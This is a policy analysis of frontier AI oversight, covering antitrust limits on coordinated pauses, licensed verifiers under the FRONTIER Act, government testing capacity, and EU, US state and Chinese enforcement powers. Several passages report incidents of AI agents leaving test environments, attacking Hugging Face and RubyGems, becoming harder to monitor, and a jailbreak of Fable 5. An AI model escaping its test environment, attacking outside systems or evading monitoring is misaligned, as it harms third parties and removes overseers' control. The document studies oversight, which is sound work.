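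Even that may not be politically feasible. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and that the administration saw it as an attempt to keep competitors out. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Their suspicion of a broad exemption is reasonable, because companies could use safety meetings to settle release dates or shut out smaller firms. It applies less to a waiver that lists the permitted topics and requires an official in the room and a written record.

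The government could also bring the companies together itself, as it did for the accord of 29 September. But the companies agreed only to more checks and didn't agree to slow down. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the message as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An official's presence wouldn't necessarily have made a slowdown legal either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for price-fixing, even though they said federal officials had known of and approved their plan. The accord could become more useful if the White House gives it legal force, an option it was considering at the time, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,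 Safety Promises*.

Acting alone avoids most of the legal risk. Altman responded to Amodei's essay by saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start building confidence in its safety. A month earlier, OpenAI had paused some work on its Astra model because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Days before, Anthropic had insisted that it had no need to slow down, because its safeguards were already strong enough. OpenAI's pause was lawful, but its main rival continued, which is the worst result in the game for the firm that pauses.

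Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to align companies' separate decisions. Each company could publish its own promise to pause without discussing it with the others first. Companies could also warn one another about a dangerous capability without saying how they plan to respond, or have an auditor give the warning. These steps reduce the legal risk, but no company has to keep its promise. A lasting shared pause will probably require a statute or an order from an authority.

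### What happens when a rival goes ahead

Some safety frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows this if a rival releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

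Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Newer versions of the policy also make some commitments depend on what competitors do.

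There is a sensible argument for these clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on a second model annoy its users and protect few people. The threat to follow may also discourage a rival from breaking away, since in the game it could then expect a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

Letting developers relax their safeguards when a rival's are worse gives the least careful developer a large influence on everyone else's standards. If five companies each compare themselves with the other four, all five can call the risk they add marginal. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether its rival's are worse, although much of the evidence about the rival is private. It would be safer if someone outside both companies had to confirm the comparison first.

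In its Charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). An agreement between OpenAI and the rival to do this could raise antitrust questions.

### Reporting a rival

Competitors can test one another's public products as any customer can, and they have the expertise to recognise a serious failure. They are much less likely to know how a rival uses its own models internally. A competitor could have found a jailbreak in Fable 5, for example, but would have had little chance of noticing that OpenAI's monitoring in July was too weak.

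The closest thing to a competitor's report in 2026 came from Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak. Amazon makes its own AI models but is also an investor in Anthropic, so its motives were mixed. A rival with no stake in Anthropic would have had more to gain from Fable 5's weeks offline, and more reason to exaggerate the problem.

Authorities should still accept such reports, because a warning can be true whatever the motive behind it. They can ask for a test that someone else can repeat, then run it on several models, including those of the company that complained. Anthropic's comparison in June was useful for this reason, but an authority should have done it, preferably before the order. A company has less to gain from exaggerating if it knows its own model will face the same test.

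### Giving evidence and sitting in judgment

Competitors can also help an authority that has already opened a case. If a developer claims that a test is impossible or would take six months, a rival that has done it in three weeks can say so. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment and published the results, so direct rivals can do this kind of work. However, competitors have an interest in steering the authority towards tests that their own models pass. The authority can limit this by asking several companies the same questions and publishing as much of their advice as it can. It should also keep each company's confidential evidence from the others, since sharing it could raise antitrust problems and give competitors an advantage.

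In a 2023 survey of 51 experts, which Alaga and Schuett cite, having one lab scrutinize another was among the least popular safety measures, scoring 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents from the labs rated it 1.2, academics 0.3, and civil society respondents 0.2, but these differences were not statistically significant.

Giving competitors a vote on the decision is much harder to justify. If only one company has had to stop, its competitors gain by keeping it stopped. If all of them have stopped, they all lose revenue and gain by voting to resume. In either case, the public would learn little from their votes about whether the model was safe. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warns that regulation of the kind Amodei wants could entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors, and giving developers seats on the deciding body would increase that danger.

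Competitors should be able to submit evidence before the decision, and the developer should be able to answer it, but people with no stake in the competition should make the decision. A panel of AI developers with the power to halt a rival would invite suspicion of self-interest, even when it was right. A similar problem arose when North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board had no immunity from antitrust law because the state did not actively supervise it.

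## Who should check the developer's evidence?

If competitors are to give evidence without judging it, someone else has to judge it. The main candidates are government testing institutes, private verifiers that the government licenses and developers pay, monitors placed inside the company, and outside evaluators the company invites in. Government institutes and invited evaluators already test frontier models, while licensed verifiers and embedded monitors exist mainly in bills and proposals.

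| | Access | Staff | Who pays | Independence | Does a finding bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | What developers agree to share, plus classified intelligence | Civil servants, paid less than in industry | Taxpayers | Strong towards companies, weaker towards political leaders | No |
| Licensed private verifiers | Unredacted records, staff and systems, if the law requires it | Specialists at market pay | The developer | Depends on the licensing rules | The developer must reply, and the government may act |
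| Embedded monitors | Close to an employee's, all year round | Officials or outside specialists | Government or the developer | Good at first, but may fade with familiarity | Only if a law says so |
| Invited evaluators | What the company allows, while it allows it | Small teams, mostly from non-profits | Mostly donors | No fee to lose, but they need to be asked back | No |

### Following a framework and having a good one

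A checker can assess whether a developer followed its safety framework, or whether the framework was good enough. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, compares these two tasks to marking an essay. A marker can see at a glance whether the student answered the question, but judging the argument takes work.

Suppose a developer's framework requires five tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons but doesn't cover internal use. The developer would pass a compliance audit by running all five, even if its staff had spent months using a model that nobody had tested for sabotage.

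The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, separates auditing a developer's compliance from judging whether its safeguards are adequate. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Under that version, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years needs an annual compliance audit, which any competent third party may perform. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also pay a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and practices are adequate. Trahan has since revised the bill, but her new version still relies on private verifiers.

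Roughly five companies are that large, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. King points out that, under the definition, a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and still escape the adequacy check if it had little to sell.

The bill counts a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model should bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. A verifier who puts the chance of disaster at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and approve, while one who puts it at 3% would calculate $30 billion and object. Current tests can't reliably tell those probabilities apart, so a company would have good reason to look for a verifier who tends to choose the lower one.

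Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December, but these auditors will have even less guidance. Stan reports that the companies have until 31 January, a month later, to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical controls, which the auditors will presumably check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the arrangement is voluntary. ARI and its allies want Congress to make audits compulsory and independent.

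### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory behind licensed verifiers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. In their scheme, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show they know how to achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete on price and on the quality of their methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver the result.

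Licensing verifiers based on their track records works best when results show up quickly. An unusual number of crashes would soon expose a bad regulator of delivery vans, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose the clients of a careless verifier run a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, and those of a careful one run 0.5%. After five years, the careless verifier still has about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with about 98% for the careful one. The government would learn very little from their records about which deserved a licence.

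The FRONTIER Act therefore depends heavily on judging in advance the methods of verifiers, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). To become an IVO, a firm must send the Commerce Department a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it will have problems corrected and how its methods will keep up with the technology. A new Under Secretary for AI Security grants the licence after finding that the firm is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that an earlier draft would have given the licensing role to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre.

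Once hired, the IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those involved in internal use. It must report at least every six months, and it sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to explain in writing what it will do about any recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough.

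Six months is a long time in this industry. Anthropic released Fable 5 two months after it announced Mythos Preview. The bill partly allows for this. An IVO must report within a week if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and the Under Secretary can ask for an extra assessment at any time.

If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then issue an emergency order. Otherwise, the July text requires a developer to answer an IVO's recommendations but does not expressly require it to follow them. The Under Secretary could, however, make some corrections compulsory by regulation. Nobody has to approve a model before release. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) describes this as a critical gap because neither the IVO nor the government ever has to decide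 whether to block a particular model.

### Do paid verifiers go easy on their clients?

Developers choose and pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that check their evidence. Sexton warns that badly designed IVOs could become rubber stamps, a problem other industries have had.

Bond ratings provide something close to a natural experiment. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that while only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose to about the same level as Moody's. The increase came from bonds where S&P could expect larger fees or where the borrower was weaker.

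The damage was much greater before the 2008 financial crisis. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of them were later downgraded.

Studies of financial auditors are more reassuring. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between how much auditors earned from a company's consulting work and their willingness to warn that the company might fail. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and of losing their reputation outweighed the fees. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal shows that this fear is realistic, but the fear evidently didn't prevent Andersen's misconduct.

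Both of those protections would be weaker for IVOs. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, which plaintiffs would have to prove to a higher standard than in most civil cases. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, praised the bill in a statement collected by Capitol Releases and called for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". It is hard to see how verifiers would be accountable if they can almost never be sued. The immunity has a purpose, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier and few firms would enter the business without protection. A cap on liability would deal with that problem while leaving verifiers with some financial risk.

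Reputation matters less in such a small market. A big accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. There are about five very large developers, so an IVO might have only one or two as clients, and a single strict report could cost it half its income or more.

Aircraft certification shows the risk of letting a company employ the people who check its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration allowed Boeing's own staff to do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. A House committee later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did such work said they had felt undue pressure. IVO staff would work for a separate firm, so the Boeing case counts more against monitors employed by the developer than against IVOs.

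### Changing who chooses and who pays

The best test of a remedy comes from pollution auditing. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report an experiment that changed these rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

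Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers tested the changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging a safety case, and two reviewers of an AI model may honestly disagree.

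The FRONTIER Act includes part of this package. The Under Secretary may order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and must revoke the licence of any IVO that loses its independence. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how independent the IVOs are. But developers still choose their IVO, and the bill's verification rules don't prevent them from dropping a strict one when its contract ends.

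The bill bars a compliance auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids any fee that depends on the result. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary, which is odd because IVOs have far more to judge.

Having the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from a pool funded by developers would fix the most obvious weakness. It would also remove much of the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark wanted. That loss would be modest because there are only about five customers, and especially because they might well prefer a verifier that finds little wrong. Verifiers could still compete for assignments on the quality of their work, as the government judged it.

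### Can government testers keep up?

A market for private verifiers may not be necessary when there are only about five developers to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry that would have to be built from nothing. It adds that any approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

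That capacity is currently small. In May, the think tank IFP put CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year, a third of which came from a temporary loan. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computing facilities. The centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

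IFP assumes each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power or outside specialists. The estimate is based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, but IFP says senior researchers would have to earn more. Frontier developers can offer them several times as much.

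Britain's AISI shows that a government can build a capable testing team. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, and it caught Mythos 5 attacking real systems during a test. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year on testing to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget.

The lack of capacity is mostly a political choice. If a levy split CAISI's $84 million equally among the five largest developers, each would pay about $17 million a year. These companies spend an average of at least $3.3 billion each on AI development a year, so the levy would be at most about 0.5% of that average. American drug companies already pay fees towards the government's review of their products. A levy set by law is safer than a fee that the developer negotiates with its checker, because the developer can't take its money elsewhere after a bad result.

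Private verification doesn't remove the need for public experts either. The new Under Secretary's duties under the FRONTIER Act include writing the minimum rules for safety frameworks, licensing and supervising the IVOs, and reviewing developers' reports of incidents and catastrophic risks (*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*). Officials need to understand an IVO's work to judge whether it deserves its licence. California relies on company disclosures backed by government checks, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the state needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators too.

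Funding also won't protect government testers from pressure by their superiors. Sexton says letting CAISI decide on releases would make it easier for the White House to interfere, and that government reviews can take years while new models arrive every few months. But he expects CAISI to get classified information more easily than private firms would. That is a strong reason to keep some testing in government even if IVOs do most of it, because a verifier without access to intelligence about attackers may misjudge how much a model would add to their abilities.

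### Monitors on the inside and evaluators by invitation

Periodic checks depend on the records the developer has kept, whoever carries them out. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. A monitor inside the company can see decisions as people make them. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor with an employee's access might have heard those concerns, whereas an assessor visiting every six months would have needed to know whom to ask.

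The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, though Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. One model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant and normally moves them on after no more than seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. AI companies would probably need shorter postings, because inspectors who learn a developer's methods become attractive recruits for that developer. Banning inspectors from joining the company for a year or two afterwards would help, but would make the job harder to fill.

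Invited evaluators have the expertise to check a developer's evidence but no legal right to see it. METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, so it doesn't risk losing fees by criticizing them, and it has published findings that they presumably didn't welcome. But a company decides whom to invite, when, and what to redact, and a company with something to hide can choose not to invite anyone. Invited work is most useful for developing methods that a compulsory system could adopt later. It also lets outsiders check the official testers, since METR or Redwood might notice a mistake that CAISI and an IVO had both made.

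### Should the judge also be able to order a stop?

Giving one body both jobs would save time. The attack on Hugging Face peaked within days, so if an IVO took its full 72 hours to refer a similar incident, the worst might already be under way. Information also gets lost between experts and the officials who act on their advice. According to Sexton, the warning about Fable 5 in June went to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

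There are several reasons to keep the job of checking evidence separate from the power to halt a model. A private testing firm shouldn't be able to shut down part of another company's business, because the public has no say over who runs the testing firm. Government testers are accountable, but developers currently share much of their evidence with CAISI and AISI by choice, and would probably share less with testers who could shut them down immediately. A body that has cleared a model also has a reason to defend its decision when new evidence comes in. Finally, stopping a model affects hospitals, network defenders and other users, and specialists in AI testing have no particular skill in weighing those users' interests.

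Air safety in the United States already separates investigators from regulators. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but the power to ground aircraft belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration. The Transportation Department must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days and give its reasons if it rejects them.

A public official should decide whether to halt development, but the body that judges a developer's evidence should be able to force that official to answer its warnings. The FRONTIER Act's referral rule gives the IVO 72 hours to warn the Commerce Secretary but sets no matching deadline for the Secretary to reply. Ninety days would be far too long to wait for a reply about a frontier model. Requiring the Secretary to reply in writing, with reasons, within another 72 hours would make a serious warning difficult to ignore.

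## What can regulators already order in Europe, the US states and China?

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, already has much of the power that bills before Congress would give to American officials. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the Commission can demand a developer's evidence, test a model and order the developer to take it off the European market. American states and Britain can do much less. China makes companies get approval before offering a chatbot to the public, but its officials mostly check what the chatbot says.

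### From a warning to a recall in the EU

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers.

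A case can begin with the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the office. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the stricter rules. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. A simple majority of the panel, 31 members, must also vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

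That could be slow in an emergency, and experts who found only a gap in a developer's testing might struggle to call it a concrete risk. But the AI Office can open a case without an alert, and it may do nothing after receiving one.

The office would normally start with *Article 91*, which lets the Commission request documents and information, such as technical documentation and reports on the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, *Article 92* lets the office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It can therefore test a model because evidence is missing, even if nobody has found a danger.

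These tests could go much deeper than most invited evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model and any access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. It can appoint outside experts, and must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in the previous 12 months.

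Article 93 contains the strongest powers. The Commission may request that a developer meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

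The AI Office may talk to the developer before requesting any of this. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. That would give a settlement like the one between Anthropic and Lutnick a clearer legal form.

A developer that refused a request would risk a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. If the model earned several billion euros a year in Europe, the company might be tempted to pay the fine and keep selling.

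The July rules also give the Commission something close to an emergency stop order. Before opening formal proceedings, it may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must point at first sight to a breach of the Act. The Commission doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, but it couldn't use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had apparently followed the Act.

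Developers would have some grounds for challenging such an order. The Commission adopted the July rules under two provisions of the AI Act that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings that may lead to fines. A developer could argue that a sales ban goes beyond settling such details. The rules also set no maximum length for an interim order and don't specify what a developer must show to have it lifted.

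### Does the Act reach training and internal use?

According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says a developer's duties apply from the start of a large pretraining run until the model is retired. But the Commission's strongest powers concern the market, and an order to withdraw a model has little effect if the company has never sold it.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that, according to lawyers, this exemption prevents the Commission from acting on incidents during testing. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Commission has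 the powers it needs, but even he said the power to restrict or recall applies to models already on the EU market.

The attack on Hugging Face involved models on both sides of this line. The Commission would have a much stronger case for restricting GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, than the internal prototype that led the attack.

Internal use raises a similar problem. The Act's preamble exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only sorts the company's documents would probably qualify, but one that writes the code for its commercial successor is harder to classify, because the successor is a product that the company might not have finished without it.

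The Commission can still use its control over sales to influence how models are trained. A developer that wants to sell its next model in Europe has to account for the risks during training, and could face a fine or a restriction if it managed them badly. This gives the developer a reason to be careful, but doesn't let anyone interrupt a training run that is going wrong.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could clarify which safety measures they may demand, which might include limits on internet access until a developer fixes a problem. Such limits would have helped more in July than a recall, since the agents needed the internet to reach Hugging Face. Pandit also warned that a developer facing restrictions on a model could say it had shut that model down and switched to another.

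### What the Commission has done so far

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The procedural rules followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The EU also amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law that postponed some rules on high-risk uses of AI but left the powers over general-purpose models in place. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no changes to Articles 92 and 93.

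The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers how they secure their models, let outsiders test them and monitor their use. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

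Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

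In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

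The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, monitoring and AI that improves itself. Its members include Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission mentions no alert in its account of the panel's work, and it has not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these powers. Several civil society groups have asked EU leaders to make sure the information requests are followed by evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market.

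Enforcement may take a long time. Christoph compares enforcement by the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. It fined X in December 2025, about two years after opening the case. The AI Office has fewer staff, and a developer may replace its leading model several times in two years.

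Another European law has produced faster results. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority was concerned about privacy and children's access, and had not tested the model for dangerous abilities. In April it published a list of changes OpenAI had to make, including better privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data. ChatGPT returned about four weeks after the block. The authority gave OpenAI clearer conditions for restarting than Lutnick gave Anthropic in 2026.

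### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the binding rules written for frontier developers come from the states, apart from the export controls that Lutnick used in June. The state rules mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing, and Congress may still override them.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

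Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, although several violations could add up. SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a model. The attorney general might try to get a court order by arguing that a breach of SB 53 violates California's general law against unlawful business practices, but that would be a new use of the general law.

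The law also leaves much of the standard to the developer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the passage was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods. A regulator that wrote its own standard would not have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant.

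SB 53 may not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. The law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so any argument that a report was required would have had to rely on the deception provision.

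As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and can write further rules. New York could in time become the more capable supervisor, because California has no comparable office. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's, gives the state no power to halt a model.

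Illinois's SB 315 is another disclosure law, with independent audits as its main addition. The attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. If an auditor finds that a developer has broken its own framework, the developer may face a penalty but can keep using the model in the meantime.

### The bans that lawmakers dropped

California and New York both came close to enacting stronger laws. SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down fully. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They could have used such a model internally only to train it, evaluate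 it or comply with the law.

The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, so a judge could have stopped both a model's release and most internal use. Models would not have needed official approval in advance.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

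Events since then have given each side some evidence. Mythos Preview's hacking abilities appeared first in an expensive model from a leading company, the kind that SB 1047 targeted. But Anthropic also found that its small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration that caused trouble for Fable 5. Size is a reasonable guide to where new dangers will appear first, but it poorly predicts which models can reproduce them later.

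After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended more transparency and outside checking, and SB 53 drew on their report.

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language based on California's SB 53. Hochul wanted the two states to share a standard, and the technology industry had lobbied against separate state rules.

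The dropped bans had a weakness, because neither legislature defined how much risk was "unreasonable". Current tests are so uncertain that two careful experts could disagree about whether a risk was unreasonable, and a developer might find out only in court. The replacements avoid that problem by requiring developers to publish and follow a plan. But if a developer publishes and follows an inadequate plan, the attorney general has little to enforce.

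### Approval before release in China

China has had a form of pre-release approval since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. A company must complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities before offering a service capable of influencing public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the process with its provincial offices.

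The company tests its own service and submits the results, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and information about its training data. Officials can try the service and send it back for changes. Chinese law calls this a filing rather than a licence, but a company can't normally launch until the regulator has accepted it. A company that builds on a model someone else has already filed usually completes a simpler local registration.

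The technical standard behind these reviews lists 31 risks. Many concern political content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system or harm the country's image. Others include discrimination, privacy violations and theft of business secrets. The company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

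A pass rate suits this purpose better than it would suit catastrophic risk. A chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, but a single answer could be catastrophic if it gave someone the missing step for a biological weapon. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding.

The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the regulator can't use this process to halt training or internal use. After launch, it can order corrections and suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. This shows that a government can review public AI services on a large scale before release, though mostly with tests that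 are much easier to write and mark than those for frontier risks.

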